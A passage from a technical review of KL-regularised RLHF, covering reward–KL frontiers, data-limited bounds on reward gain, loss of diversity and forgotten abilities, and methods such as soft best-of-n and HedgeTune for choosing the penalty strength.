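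PPO's update rule doesn't seem to be the main problem either. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) trained models with PPO and with another algorithm for the same penalized objective, using Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. The two algorithms produced almost the same reward–KL curves as the penalty varied, and the remaining differences looked like noise. The paper did not estimate the frontier, but if both algorithms fall equally far below it, the cause is probably something they share.

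They all rely on a single network to serve every prompt. Best-of-n and the frontier calculation both use the actual scores of candidate responses. A model trained with PPO has to learn from its training prompts which responses the reward model scores highly, then write a good response without access to any scores. A small network may be unable to represent the tilted distribution for thousands of prompts at once. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert's textbook, likewise suggests that larger models have more room to raise reward while staying close to the base. The 7-billion-parameter model reached a larger share of its limit than the 1-billion-parameter model with every training method, but the two also had different tasks and rewards, so this is weak support.

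Calibrating rewards before training may narrow the gap. *InfAlign* (2024) did this by replacing each score with its rank among the base model's responses to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning on these ranks performed about as well as GRPO and came closer to best-of-n. That comparison measured the win rate against base responses, for which best-of-n is almost exactly optimal. Best-of-16 wins 94.1% of the time, and no model at the same divergence can improve on this by more than about 0.01 percentage points. A method could therefore close the gap in win rate and still have a larger gap in average reward.

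Best-of-n also requires a lot of compute at the large divergences in this comparison. Best-of-10,000 writes and scores 10,000 responses for every answer, whereas a trained model writes one. If safety rewards were Gaussian, best-of-n would need roughly 400 draws to match the highest gain from GRPO. K measures movement away from the base model, not compute, so a method can be far below the frontier and still use the least compute to reach its level of reward.

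### How large a budget the data can support

The Apple frontier takes the reward as given. Aouad and colleagues study the case where M comparisons are the only information about the true reward. Their model has a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards are independent and Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The developers choose M pairs to compare without knowing any rewards or which prompt will come up. The base policy does not depend on the rewards, so its average reward is μ. A tuned policy can use the comparisons and may diverge from the base policy by K nats on average.

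They prove that for every such policy

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first part is the familiar bound σ√(2K). The second follows from counting responses:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Nothing is known about any other response, so choosing one gives an average reward of μ.
2. Any gain must therefore come from responses that appear in the data and also suit the prompt. On average, there are at most 2pM of these.
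3. Let Z be the highest reward among them, minus μ, or zero if none of them is above average. No policy can gain more than the average of Z.
4. For any positive t, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(Rᵢ − μ)) over these responses, where Rᵢ is the true reward of response i. Each term averages exp(t²σ²/2), so the average of exp(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ²/2).
5. Because the exponential is convex, exp(tE[Z]) is no larger than this average. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

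The last expression has the same form as the earlier bound λK + σ²/(2λ), with t in place of 1/λ and log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so minimizing it over t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The argument holds however the developers fit the proxy, and for both noisy Bradley–Terry labels and exact ones.

To show that a large gain is possible, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair. Exact labels then give a complete ranking, and the policy picks the highest-ranked response from a random subset of suitable ones. The subset has at most e^K members, which keeps the divergence within the budget. For large budgets and datasets, the gain is close to

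σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}).

With noisy labels, responses are ranked by the share of comparisons they win. The loss from ranking mistakes goes to zero as M grows.

The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about √2 when M is extremely large and p is fixed, but the difference can be greater for realistic datasets. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the construction ranks 775 responses. About 8 of them suit a given prompt, and the best of those 8 gains about 1.4σ. The upper bound allows a gain of 4.2σ because it assumes that the policy can identify the best of 6,000 suitable responses.

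### What ten times as much data buys

Aouad and colleagues recommend setting the budget K to about log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused, while a much larger one lets the policy move further from the base model than the data can justify. The table shows the recommended budget and the upper bound on the gain.

| pM | K = log(pM), in nats | Upper bound on the gain |
|---|---|---|
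| 30 | 3.4 | 2.9σ |
| 300 | 5.7 | 3.6σ |
| 3,000 | 8.0 | 4.2σ |
| 30,000 | 10.3 | 4.7σ |

Each tenfold increase in data supports another 2.3 nats but raises the bound on reward by less each time. Increasing pM from 30 to 300 raises the bound by 0.7σ, while increasing it from 3,000 to 30,000 raises it by 0.5σ. The largest best-of-n divergence in the Apple experiment, at most 8.2 nats for n = 10,000, would require a pM of about 3,700, or 370,000 comparisons if p is 0.01.

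The main practical difficulty is that nobody can observe p, which stands for how well comparisons on some prompts apply to others. A tenfold error in p changes the recommended budget by 2.3 nats, which is a lot when the budget is 6 nats. The recommendation also assumes an efficient optimizer. PPO may need several times as much divergence for the same gain, so a limit of log(pM) on its measured K could stop training much too early.

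### Testing the data law

To test the predicted growth with M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter model. They split each prompt's responses into 300 pairs and used the gold model to label the better response in each. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts.

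They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For best-of-n, they used the proxy to choose among up to 8,192 of these responses, where n = 8,192 corresponds to about 8 nats. They also tested tilting with the calculation described above, weighting the same responses by exp(proxy reward/λ) and averaging their gold scores. For each M, they recorded the highest average gold gain over all n or all λ.

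They fitted a + b f(M) to the peak gold gain at ten values of M, using four choices of f. The table shows how much of the variation each formula explained (R²) under tilting.

| Proxy | Labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B | Exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

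Best-of-n gave almost the same results. With exact labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy, 98.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 97.2% for the 4-billion-parameter one. For the smallest proxy, log M fit almost as well, explaining 99.0%. The slow growth with M persisted when the labels were drawn from the noisy Bradley–Terry model, which reversed a third of the choices.

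The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely distinguish √log M from log M, because a straight line in log M explains about 99.8% of the variation in √log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the difference between the two fits was not statistically significant, and with noisy labels log M fit slightly better. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, the tests favored √log M.

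The two formulas give moderately different predictions. Increasing M from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons would add 30% as much improvement as the increase from 600 to 300,000 did if √log M is right, and 37% if log M is right. Increasing M to 300 million would add 85% and 111%, respectively.

A good fit to √log M also doesn't confirm the model behind the formula. That model assumes independent rewards, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair. The experiment compared each training response only once, so under the model every winner would have the same expected reward, 0.56σ above average, however many pairs there were. The test responses never appeared in any comparison, so under the model choosing among them would give no gain. The real proxies did better because they learned features that good responses share. The theory represents this generalization only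 through the constant p, so it doesn't explain why learning from more prompts should produce growth like √log M.

The amount of training may also have influenced the curve. Each update used 600 comparisons, so the proxy with the least data received one update and the proxy with the most received 500. Proxies with more data were therefore trained for longer and also saw a wider range of prompts. Training each proxy until it stopped improving would help separate these effects.

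The gold scores were not exactly Gaussian. For each of the four test prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the score distribution had a longer lower tail than upper tail, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. A short upper tail makes very high scores rarer than in the Gaussian model, so σ√(2K) probably overstates the possible gain at large divergences. That fits the Apple result, because best-of-n comes closest to the frontier when the upper tail is short.

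### Why the theory predicts a plateau instead of a fall

The fits concern the height of the peak, not the budget K* at which it occurs, so the recommendation that K grow like log(pM) is still untested. A more basic mismatch is that the theory doesn't predict any fall in the true reward.

In their proof, Aouad and colleagues use the posterior mean as the proxy, so each response's score is its expected true reward given all the comparisons. A response that the data gives no information about gets the average score μ. With this proxy, every policy that relies only on the data has the same expected true reward as expected proxy reward, so raising one raises the other equally. Once a policy has used all the information in the data, both rewards level off, and a larger budget doesn't change either one. The slope formula from the theory of proxy error gives the same result. If responses with a proxy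 score of s have an average true reward of s, the regression slope is 1 at every λ, so the true reward can't peak and then fall.

True reward falls only if the proxy's high scores are too high on average and the exaggeration is worse for some responses than for others. Uniform exaggeration only has the same effect as a smaller λ. Suppose the comparisons contain no examples of a strange kind of response whose true reward averages −1, and a neural network gives these responses scores between −3 and 3. A posterior mean that accounted for their typical quality would give them all −1, and optimization would avoid them. The network gives some of them a 3, so strong optimization selects those and the average true reward falls toward −1.

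The usual training of reward models doesn't reliably lower their scores for unfamiliar responses. The declines in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured are therefore compatible with the theorem, but the theorem doesn't explain them. For a developer with an ordinary reward model, log(pM) is at best a rough guide to how far an efficient optimizer can go before the preference data is no longer sufficient, and the true reward may start to fall well before that point.

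## Experiments on diversity and retained abilities

Training that raises reward can also make a model's responses less varied, or weaken abilities that the reward doesn't measure. If the KL divergence K predicted these losses, developers could choose λ by deciding how much loss to accept. The experiments support the claim that K predicts these losses better for abilities than for variety, partly because researchers measure variety in several ways that can change in opposite directions.

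### Measures that can disagree

Token entropy is the model's average uncertainty about its next token. It takes little compute to measure but, like the entropy of whole responses, counts paraphrases as variety. Semantic measures avoid this problem by using a second model to group responses by meaning, so they depend on how well that model does the grouping.

When a problem has several correct solutions, researchers can count the solutions directly. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, used tasks in which a program checks each response and identifies which solution it contains. If P is the probability that a response is correct and q(c) is the share of correct responses containing solution c, then

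pass@k = 1 − (1 − P)^k

distinct@k = Σ [1 − (1 − P q(c))^k]

pairwise diversity = 1 − Σ q(c)².

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k responses is correct, and distinct@k is the expected number of different correct solutions among them. Pairwise diversity is the probability that two correct responses contain different solutions. The table compares these measures for an invented problem with four solutions.

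| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 20% | 90% |
| Shares of the four solutions | 25% each | 90%, 3.3%, 3.3%, 3.3% |
| pass@8 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| distinct@8 | 1.35 | 1.65 |
| Pairwise diversity | 0.75 | 0.19 |

After training, a set of eight responses contains more distinct solutions only because more of the responses are correct. The correct responses are much less varied than before. Token entropy could rise or fall, since it also depends on wording.

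Large models also give accurate answers with little variety. d'Aliberti and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to color 128 graphs, eight times each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but the eight answers for each graph contained an average of only 1.16 different colorings. Across all their tasks, seven leading models solved 99% of problems with an average pairwise diversity of 0.23. The most varied model with under 2 billion parameters had a diversity of 0.57 but solved only 27% of problems.

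### Changing the penalty on five tasks

To see what a KL penalty preserves, d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B at λ = 0.001, 0.01, 0.04, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The tasks were graph coloring, arithmetic puzzles, Python programming, step-by-step algebra, and choosing ingredients for a snack that meets nutritional limits. Correct responses earned a reward of 1 and others 0. They used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation, so the reward keeps its original scale.

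They compared the penalty with a replay method that stores one example of each correct solution found during training, up to 16 per problem, and trains on the stored solutions with equal weight. The table shows two of the tasks. The pass@8 values without a penalty are averages of only two runs.

| | Ingredients: pass@8 | Ingredients: pairwise diversity | Algebra: pass@8 | Algebra: pairwise diversity |
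|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or replay | 0.531 | 0.000 | 0.460 | 0.000 |
| λ = 0.3 | 0.825 | 0.931 | 0.207 | 0.099 |
| Replay | 0.797 | 0.557 | 0.816 | 0.039 |

On the ingredients task, the penalty preserved nearly all the variety and gave the highest pass@8. On algebra, it preserved slightly more variety than replay but left the model much less likely to find a correct answer. Replay's correct algebra answers nearly always took the same steps, so its advantage was almost entirely in correctness.

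The base model's quality can explain both results. Its pairwise diversity on the ingredients task was already 0.91. By the ratio law, equally rewarded solutions keep the same odds relative to each other as in the base model, so the optimum should preserve this diversity at any positive λ. The measured value of 0.931 is close to that prediction.

The optimum also depends on how often the base model succeeds. At λ = 0.3, tilting multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(1/0.3), or about 28. A base success rate of 20% would rise to 88%, but a rate of 0.1% would rise only to 2.7%. If every problem were equally hard, a 2.7% success rate would give a pass@8 of 0.20, close to the algebra result. The algebra task was probably much harder for the base model, since even the untrained 7-billion-parameter version had a pass@8 of only 0.23 on it, compared with 0.88 on ingredients. But the small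 model may also not have reached the optimum, so this calculation doesn't prove that the base model alone caused the poor result.

The penalty also did better than replay on Python, while replay did better on graph coloring at every λ tested. A penalty can preserve only variety that the base model already has, and replay can preserve only solutions that training finds. Replay also requires extra computation for its stored examples.

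Removing the penalty doesn't guarantee that a model will learn more. In one run on the algebra task with a different algorithm and no penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@8 rose from 0.23 to 0.37 and then fell to zero, with none of its 4,096 final responses correct. Replay prevented this failure, and pass@8 ended at 0.74.

The loss of variety also appeared on standard mathematics tests. Dr. GRPO without replay lowered pass@32 on four of six benchmarks. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, pass@32 fell from 0.875 to 0.767. These tests check only the final answer, so they can't show whether the model lost some of its ways of reaching the same answer.

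### How training loses correct solutions

A simpler task shows how solutions can disappear even when they all earn the same reward. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to find paths between points in a 100-node graph. The reward was 1 for a valid path and 0 for an invalid one.

They prove that without a KL penalty, the model's distribution over valid next nodes moves further from an even split on average, even after the model has stopped making mistakes. Training raises the score of whichever node the model chose and lowers the others. These changes average to zero, but the divergence from an even split is a convex function of the scores, so they still increase it on average. For example, if two valid nodes each have a probability of 50%, one large update can raise whichever node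 the model chose to 73% and lower the other to 27%. The model is then more likely to choose the same node again, which would raise its score further.

This proof applies to a basic form of reinforcement learning that rewards every correct response. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the reward produces no update when every response in a group is correct. The random drift therefore stops once the model is always correct, but solutions that have disappeared don't return. In d'Aliberti and colleagues' unpenalized Python runs, only 1.5% of groups contained both correct and incorrect responses, so the other 98.5% gave no reward signal.

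With a penalty, Wang and colleagues prove that training can settle only where each next node k either has zero probability or has a probability proportional to

π0(k) exp(p(k)/λ),

where p(k) is the probability that a path through k turns out to be valid. This is the tilted distribution applied to one step, except for nodes that the model has stopped choosing.

The experimental results matched the theorems. Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs, but 100 samples for a pair eventually contained just one distinct path. Accuracy on new pairs fell as the paths became less varied. Raising the penalty weight λ preserved more distinct paths and lowered training accuracy. It also reduced overfitting but limited how much accuracy on new pairs improved.

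Wang and colleagues explain this trade-off the same way as the results on algebra and ingredients. The penalty keeps a valid step that is rare in the base model from disappearing, but also from becoming common. This helps when the base model is already capable and hurts when the model needs to change a lot.

### Entropy and reward in reasoning models

Token entropy also falls in larger reasoning models. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, with automatic checks as rewards and no KL penalty. The first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy.

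They fitted the formula

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where R is accuracy on test problems, H is the average token entropy on training prompts, and a and b are constants for each model and dataset. If entropy falls from 1 nat to 0.5, accuracy rises by 1.07a, while the next half nat adds only 0.65a. At zero entropy, the formula gives a maximum accuracy of b − a.

When fitted to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, the formula also predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three algorithms gave nearly the same curve for one model. But Cui and colleagues acknowledge that studies using other models or training data found different entropy patterns.

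The fitted formula has a different basis from the exact identity H = C − K, which contains no reward and uses the entropy and cross-entropy of whole responses. Cui and colleagues measure entropy per token and accuracy on different prompts. If we ignore these differences and hold C constant, their formula becomes

R = b − a exp(C − K).

Each added nat of divergence then reduces b − R by 63%, until R reaches its maximum of b − a at K = C. This curve has a finite slope near the base model, whereas the reward–KL frontier starts out proportional to √K, so its slope there is infinite. The fitted curve therefore describes how accuracy and entropy change during training with λ at zero, rather than the optimal trade-off in different units.

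Perfect accuracy does not require zero entropy, because a model can give only correct responses and still keep the base model's variety among them. The fitted maximum at zero entropy extrapolates the trend in these training runs and is not a limit on what the models could learn.

Cui and colleagues also derive how training changes entropy. For an idealized form of policy-gradient training with a small step size η, the change is about

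−η Cov(log π, A),

where A is a response's reward minus the average. Entropy falls when training favors responses that are already likely and rises when it favors rare ones. The formula matches the earlier derivative of entropy along the tilted distributions, with η in place of a small increase in 1/λ. In their experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a closely related covariance stayed positive throughout training, and entropy kept falling.

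KL-Cov builds on this result by penalizing changes to the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. The penalty measures distance from a recent version of the model, not from the base model. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide for an open-source training library, reports that KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary GRPO did once GRPO's entropy had leveled off. Average accuracy rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The original fitted curve links higher entropy to lower accuracy, so it can't predict the effect of a method that changes entropy directly.

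*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some researchers try to prevent low entropy because they think it stops learning, while others report that lower entropy goes with better performance. A correlation between entropy and performance during training doesn't show whether changing one would change the other.

### Constant entropy with less visible variety

An image generator can lose variety without any change in its entropy. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, studied flow models, which turn random noise into an image over many small steps. In the version used for reinforcement learning, each step draws from a Gaussian. The neural network sets the mean, and a fixed schedule sets the variance.

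The entropy of a Gaussian depends on its variance, not its mean, so training the network can't change the entropy of any step. Training can still change the means so that different starting noise leads to similar images. Tan and colleagues found that policy entropy stayed constant during training while variation in the pixels and in the reward model's features declined. For example, portraits became more alike, and so did living rooms.

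K can still change in these models. For each step, it equals the squared distance between the new and base means, divided by twice the variance. Since H is constant and H = C − K, C rises by one nat for every nat of K. A KL penalty would therefore limit how much the images change, but it would penalize a change that makes them more alike and an equally large one that preserves variety by the same amount.

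Tan and colleagues propose measuring "perceptual entropy" instead of policy entropy, using features from a network that recognizes visual content. They fit the same exponential relation between reward and entropy as Cui and colleagues, but with this new measure. The measure depends on the chosen features, so it can miss any variety that those features don't capture.

### KL divergence and forgotten abilities

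Learning one task can also make a model worse at others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on fixed example answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks for knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and programming. When the two methods performed similarly on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the older abilities much better.

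KL divergence on prompts from the new task predicted this forgetting, so developers can estimate it without collecting prompts for every ability they want to preserve. The main predictor was K′, the divergence averaged over the base model's responses, whereas the usual penalty limits K.

For language models, a quadratic function of K′ explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The relationship was stronger in a small image-recognition experiment, where researchers could train many more models to completion. They trained a network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even while testing whether it still recognized clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure explained.

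| Measure of change | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| K′ (averaged over base responses) | 96% |
| K (averaged over tuned responses) | 93% |
| Total variation between output distributions | 80% |
| Change in network weights | 34–58%, depending on the measure |
| Change in internal activations | 52–55% |

K was therefore almost as good a predictor as K′ in this small experiment. K′ can also rise for a harmless reason. Suppose a base model answers wrongly 10% of the time, and training reduces this to one in a million without changing the relative probabilities of the correct answers. K is then 0.11 nats, but K′ is about 1.06 nats and keeps growing as errors become rarer.

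The digit experiment also tested whether the divergence itself matters. The network could answer with any odd digit for an odd number and any even digit for an even one, so Shenfeld and colleagues could choose training labels that were always correct but otherwise as close as possible to the base model's answers. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning preserved abilities about as well as reinforcement learning itself. These results suggest that the choice of training answers affects forgetting more than the training algorithm does.

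Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning moves a model less than supervised training does because it trains on the model's own responses. They also prove, for pass/fail rewards and under simplifying assumptions, that among always-correct models it approaches the one with the smallest K. This conflicts with the collapse measured by d'Aliberti and colleagues. On the ingredients task, a pairwise diversity of 0.91 corresponds to about 11 equally common solutions, so always giving the same one adds about log 11, or 2.4 nats, to the minimum K. The results probably differ because the proof uses exact updates, while real training samples only a few responses at a time. Even if reinforcement learning doesn't reach the minimum, it can still move the model much less than supervised training.

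*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but a weaker link between forgetting and KL. Across its models, methods and datasets, K′ correlated at 0.52 with the loss of other abilities, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. The paper estimated K′ from only 100 examples per evaluation, and noise in these estimates would weaken the correlation. But it found cases where a larger divergence didn't lead to more forgetting, so a single KL limit is unlikely to protect every ability equally.

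Training can weaken a model's ability to take another point of view when a user instructs it to. Dierking and colleagues trained models to prefer one side of cultural-value questions, such as individual choice over group loyalty, then told them to answer from each side. After the same number of training steps, models trained with a smaller λ were worse at adopting the opposing view, with both RLHF and DPO.

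Random loss of rare responses can't explain the RLHF result, because each question had only two allowed answers and the researchers calculated the average reward and KL penalty exactly. In supervised runs, most failures occurred when the model also couldn't recognize which answer matched the requested view. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability while mostly preserving the model's default opinions. Developers may therefore be able to recover an ability without undoing the rest of the training.

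### Separating λ from the training method

Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty in their reinforcement-learning runs. Their models reached different divergences because they differed in algorithm, training data and settings such as the learning rate. The results support monitoring divergence to detect forgetting, but they don't show how much forgetting a larger λ would prevent. The digit experiment comes closer to testing cause and effect, since it changed the labels while still using supervised training, but it didn't vary λ either.

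The experiments on ModeBench, planning and cultural values varied λ within a single algorithm, so we can attribute differences in their results to λ for the models, tasks and training lengths tested. But a stronger penalty can also slow learning, so a model that preserves more variety after a fixed number of steps may have learned less. The low algebra score at λ = 0.3 could reflect a poor optimum or unfinished training. These experiments also used small models or restricted answers to two choices, so they don't establish a good λ for a large general-purpose model.

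Researchers could run a better test by training the same base model with the same algorithm at several values of λ, continuing each run until its reward stopped improving. They could record K in every run and compare variety and older abilities at equal reward. If two models had the same reward and K but retained different numbers of solutions, limiting K alone couldn't guarantee variety.

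## Ways of setting the penalty, and what training practice shows

Training a separate model at each of several penalty strengths takes a lot of compute, and comparing the models requires a reliable measure of quality. Researchers have proposed search methods that use less compute, and penalties that require knowing less about the true reward.

### Trying many penalties with one trained model

Decoding-time realignment, introduced by Liu and colleagues, needs only the base model and one tuned model. If the tuned model is the tilted distribution for λ, then the optimum for a penalty of λ/s is proportional to

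π0(y) [πλ(y)/π0(y)]^s.

Setting s = 2 halves the penalty, and s = 0.5 doubles it. In the three-response example at λ = 1.44, the ratios for A, B and C are 1/2, 1 and 2. Squaring them, multiplying by the base probabilities and normalizing gives 1/11, 2/11 and 8/11, which is the optimum for λ = 0.72.

Nobody can normalize over every possible text, so the method works one token at a time. It adds s times the tuned model's logits (its raw scores for the possible next tokens) to (1 − s) times the base model's logits, then samples from the result. This only approximates the optimum. Suppose the base model is equally likely to begin a response with X or Y. After X the reward is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and after Y it is always 1. The optimum at λ = 1 begins with X 61% of the time. Halving λ should raise this to 79%, but the token-by-token method gives only 70%.

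In a summarization test, Liu and colleagues trained a T5-Large model at λ = 0.1 and used it to imitate models trained with penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. They then trained separate models at those penalties for comparison. When a larger language model judged the summaries, the results for the imitations agreed well with those for the retrained models, and in both cases a penalty weaker than 0.1 worked better.

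The method doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, so Liu and colleagues suggest using it to find promising values and then retraining only at those. Large values of s are risky. In their test, a PaLM 2 model rewrote lists of arguments as prose, and s = 5 made it copy the arguments and lose coherence. Raising the ratios to a high power also exaggerates any drift unrelated to the reward. The developer still has to judge the responses at each setting.

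### Finding the peak from paired scores

HedgeTune, from Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the setting at which the true reward peaks. It needs both a proxy score and a true score for a sample of responses, but no access to the model's probabilities. For best-of-n, it works as follows:

1. Sample responses from the base model and score them with the proxy and with a trusted judge, which may be too slow for everyday use.
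2. Replace each proxy score with its rank u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest.
3. For a given n, weight the responses by nu^(n−1), the factor by which best-of-n changes their probability. Then average r × (1/n + log u) to estimate how fast the true reward changes as n grows.
4. Search for the n at which this slope is zero, and round it to a whole number.

In one of their examples, the true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled to have a maximum of 1. It is highest at the 92nd percentile of proxy scores and falls to zero at the top. The average true reward from best-of-n peaks at n = √156, about 12.5. Best-of-12 and best-of-13 both average 0.68, compared with 0.19 for a single draw and 0.27 for best-of-100.

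The search is reliable if the true reward has only one turning point. Khalaf and colleagues' theorem claims this, but under conditions that are too broad. If there are several turning points, the search may stop at a lower peak or a minimum. A developer can avoid this by using the same scores to estimate the true reward at every n and choosing the n with the highest estimate. Both methods need many scored responses when n is large, because best-of-1,000 mostly selects from the top 0.1%, and a sample of 10,000 contains only about 10 such responses.

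Khalaf and colleagues first tested HedgeTune on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, with a proxy that they had reversed for the best 5% to 20%. HedgeTune found the peaks this created. They then trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a larger reward model and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Overoptimization was worse with less data or with 25% of the labels flipped. In some runs the true reward fell from the start, so the best choice was n = 1. In others it fell or stayed flat and then rose at large n, so a search limited to small n would have missed the improvement.

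### Randomizing the number of draws

Best-of-Poisson draws a number N from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates N + 1 responses, and returns the one with the highest proxy score. This multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by

(1 + μu) exp(−μ(1 − u)).

Best-of-Poisson's density has the same exponential factor as a distribution tilted by rank with λ = 1/μ, and its other factor changes slowly near the top rank. At equal average rank, its KL divergence from the base distribution is therefore at most 0.007 nats higher than the tilted distribution's.

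Ordinary best-of-n is also close to optimal by this measure. Best-of-2 uses about 0.02 nats more than necessary, and best-of-16 only 0.002. The main advantage of Best-of-Poisson is that μ can take any positive value, so it can reach divergences between those of best-of-2 and best-of-3. HedgeTune can tune μ the same way it tunes n, but with a different slope formula.

The 0.007-nat result applies when the reward is a response's rank. If raw proxy scores have a long upper tail, tilting by the scores can gain much more than Best-of-Poisson, because Best-of-Poisson never raises a response's probability by more than a factor of μ + 1. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using Best-of-Poisson to explore what RLHF would produce at different penalties without training a model for each. This would show roughly what a perfect optimizer could achieve, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO and GRPO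 fall well short of that.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r̂/λ). A very small λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large one gives a single draw from the base model. As n grows with λ fixed, the method approaches the tilted distribution, so extra draws can't push its divergence from the base model past the limit set by λ.

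If the rewards lie between 0 and R, its divergence is at most

log[n / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−R/λ))],

as Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) prove in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*. This bound ignores how common high rewards are. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) give a better one in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*. For each set of n draws, they compute

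log n − H(w),

where H(w) is the entropy of the selection probabilities. Averaged over many sets, this is never below the true divergence of soft best-of-n. It also never exceeds the divergence of the tilted distribution by more than log 2, or 0.69 nats, and their numerical search suggests that the largest possible excess is nearer 0.15.

In the three-response example with n = 2 and λ = 1.44, soft best-of-n has a divergence of 0.03 nats, compared with 0.07 for the new bound and 0.47 for the older one. Phan and colleagues' formula is algebraically the same as the estimate of K that Monteiro Paes and colleagues used for their frontiers. Those estimates therefore can't overstate K by much on average, but they can still be far too low when the samples miss rare responses.

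Aminian and colleagues also bound how far soft best-of-n falls short of the best possible true reward. Their bound has three terms:

- The first grows with the proxy's error. As λ falls, it gives more weight to the largest errors.
- The second shrinks as n grows.
- The third is λ log(1/p), where p is the base probability of the truly best responses.

A smaller λ increases the first term and reduces the third, so an intermediate λ can give the lowest bound. That λ may not give the best responses, because the bound can be very loose. For example, if the best responses and those the proxy scores highest each have a total base probability of 1 in 10,000, a typical error of 1% of the reward range makes the first term twice that range.

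The experiments are more persuasive. Aminian and colleagues selected responses from a 1-billion-parameter model using either a strong or a weak reward model, then used a language model to judge their quality. With the weak reward model, quality declined at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the decline. In Khalaf and colleagues' runs with trained proxies, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ matched the peak true reward of best-of-n and kept it almost flat as n grew further. But λ must be tuned against true scores, and HedgeTune's guarantee of a single turning point doesn't extend to soft best-of-n.

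### Tempering the base model

A developer can also change how much the base model's own preferences count. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, use a distribution proportional to

π0(y)^α exp(r̂(y)/λ).

With α = 1, the formula gives the tilted distribution. A larger α favors responses that are more likely under the base model, and α = 0 ignores the base model's probabilities. SLOP (sharpened logarithmic opinion pool) extends the formula to several models, each with its own weight. To set the weights, the developer generates candidate answers to a small set of questions with known solutions, then adjusts the weights to raise the average true reward of the selected answers.

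Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino first combined a vision-language model with artificial proxies of varying accuracy on multiple-choice science questions. They calibrated on 200 questions and tested on another 4,041. The model alone scored 63.4% when sampling and 66.1% when always giving its most likely answer. The combination generally did better than either the model or the proxy alone. When a proxy was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly chance, calibration gave it a negative weight, so its picks helped rule answers out.

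In a second test, four small language models scored up to 200 candidate solutions to each grade-school math problem. The calibration again used 200 questions with known answers. The table gives accuracy by the model that wrote the candidates.

| Model writing the candidates | Single sample | Strongest best-of-n baseline | Highest calibrated SLOP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
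| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Most of the improvement came from having many candidates to choose from. Calibration added one to three points for the weaker models and nothing for the strongest. These tests count only correct answers, so they don't measure tempering's effect on variety. By the ratio law, setting α = 2 squares the base odds between two equally rewarded answers, turning 9 to 1 into 81 to 1.

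### Penalizing rare responses more heavily

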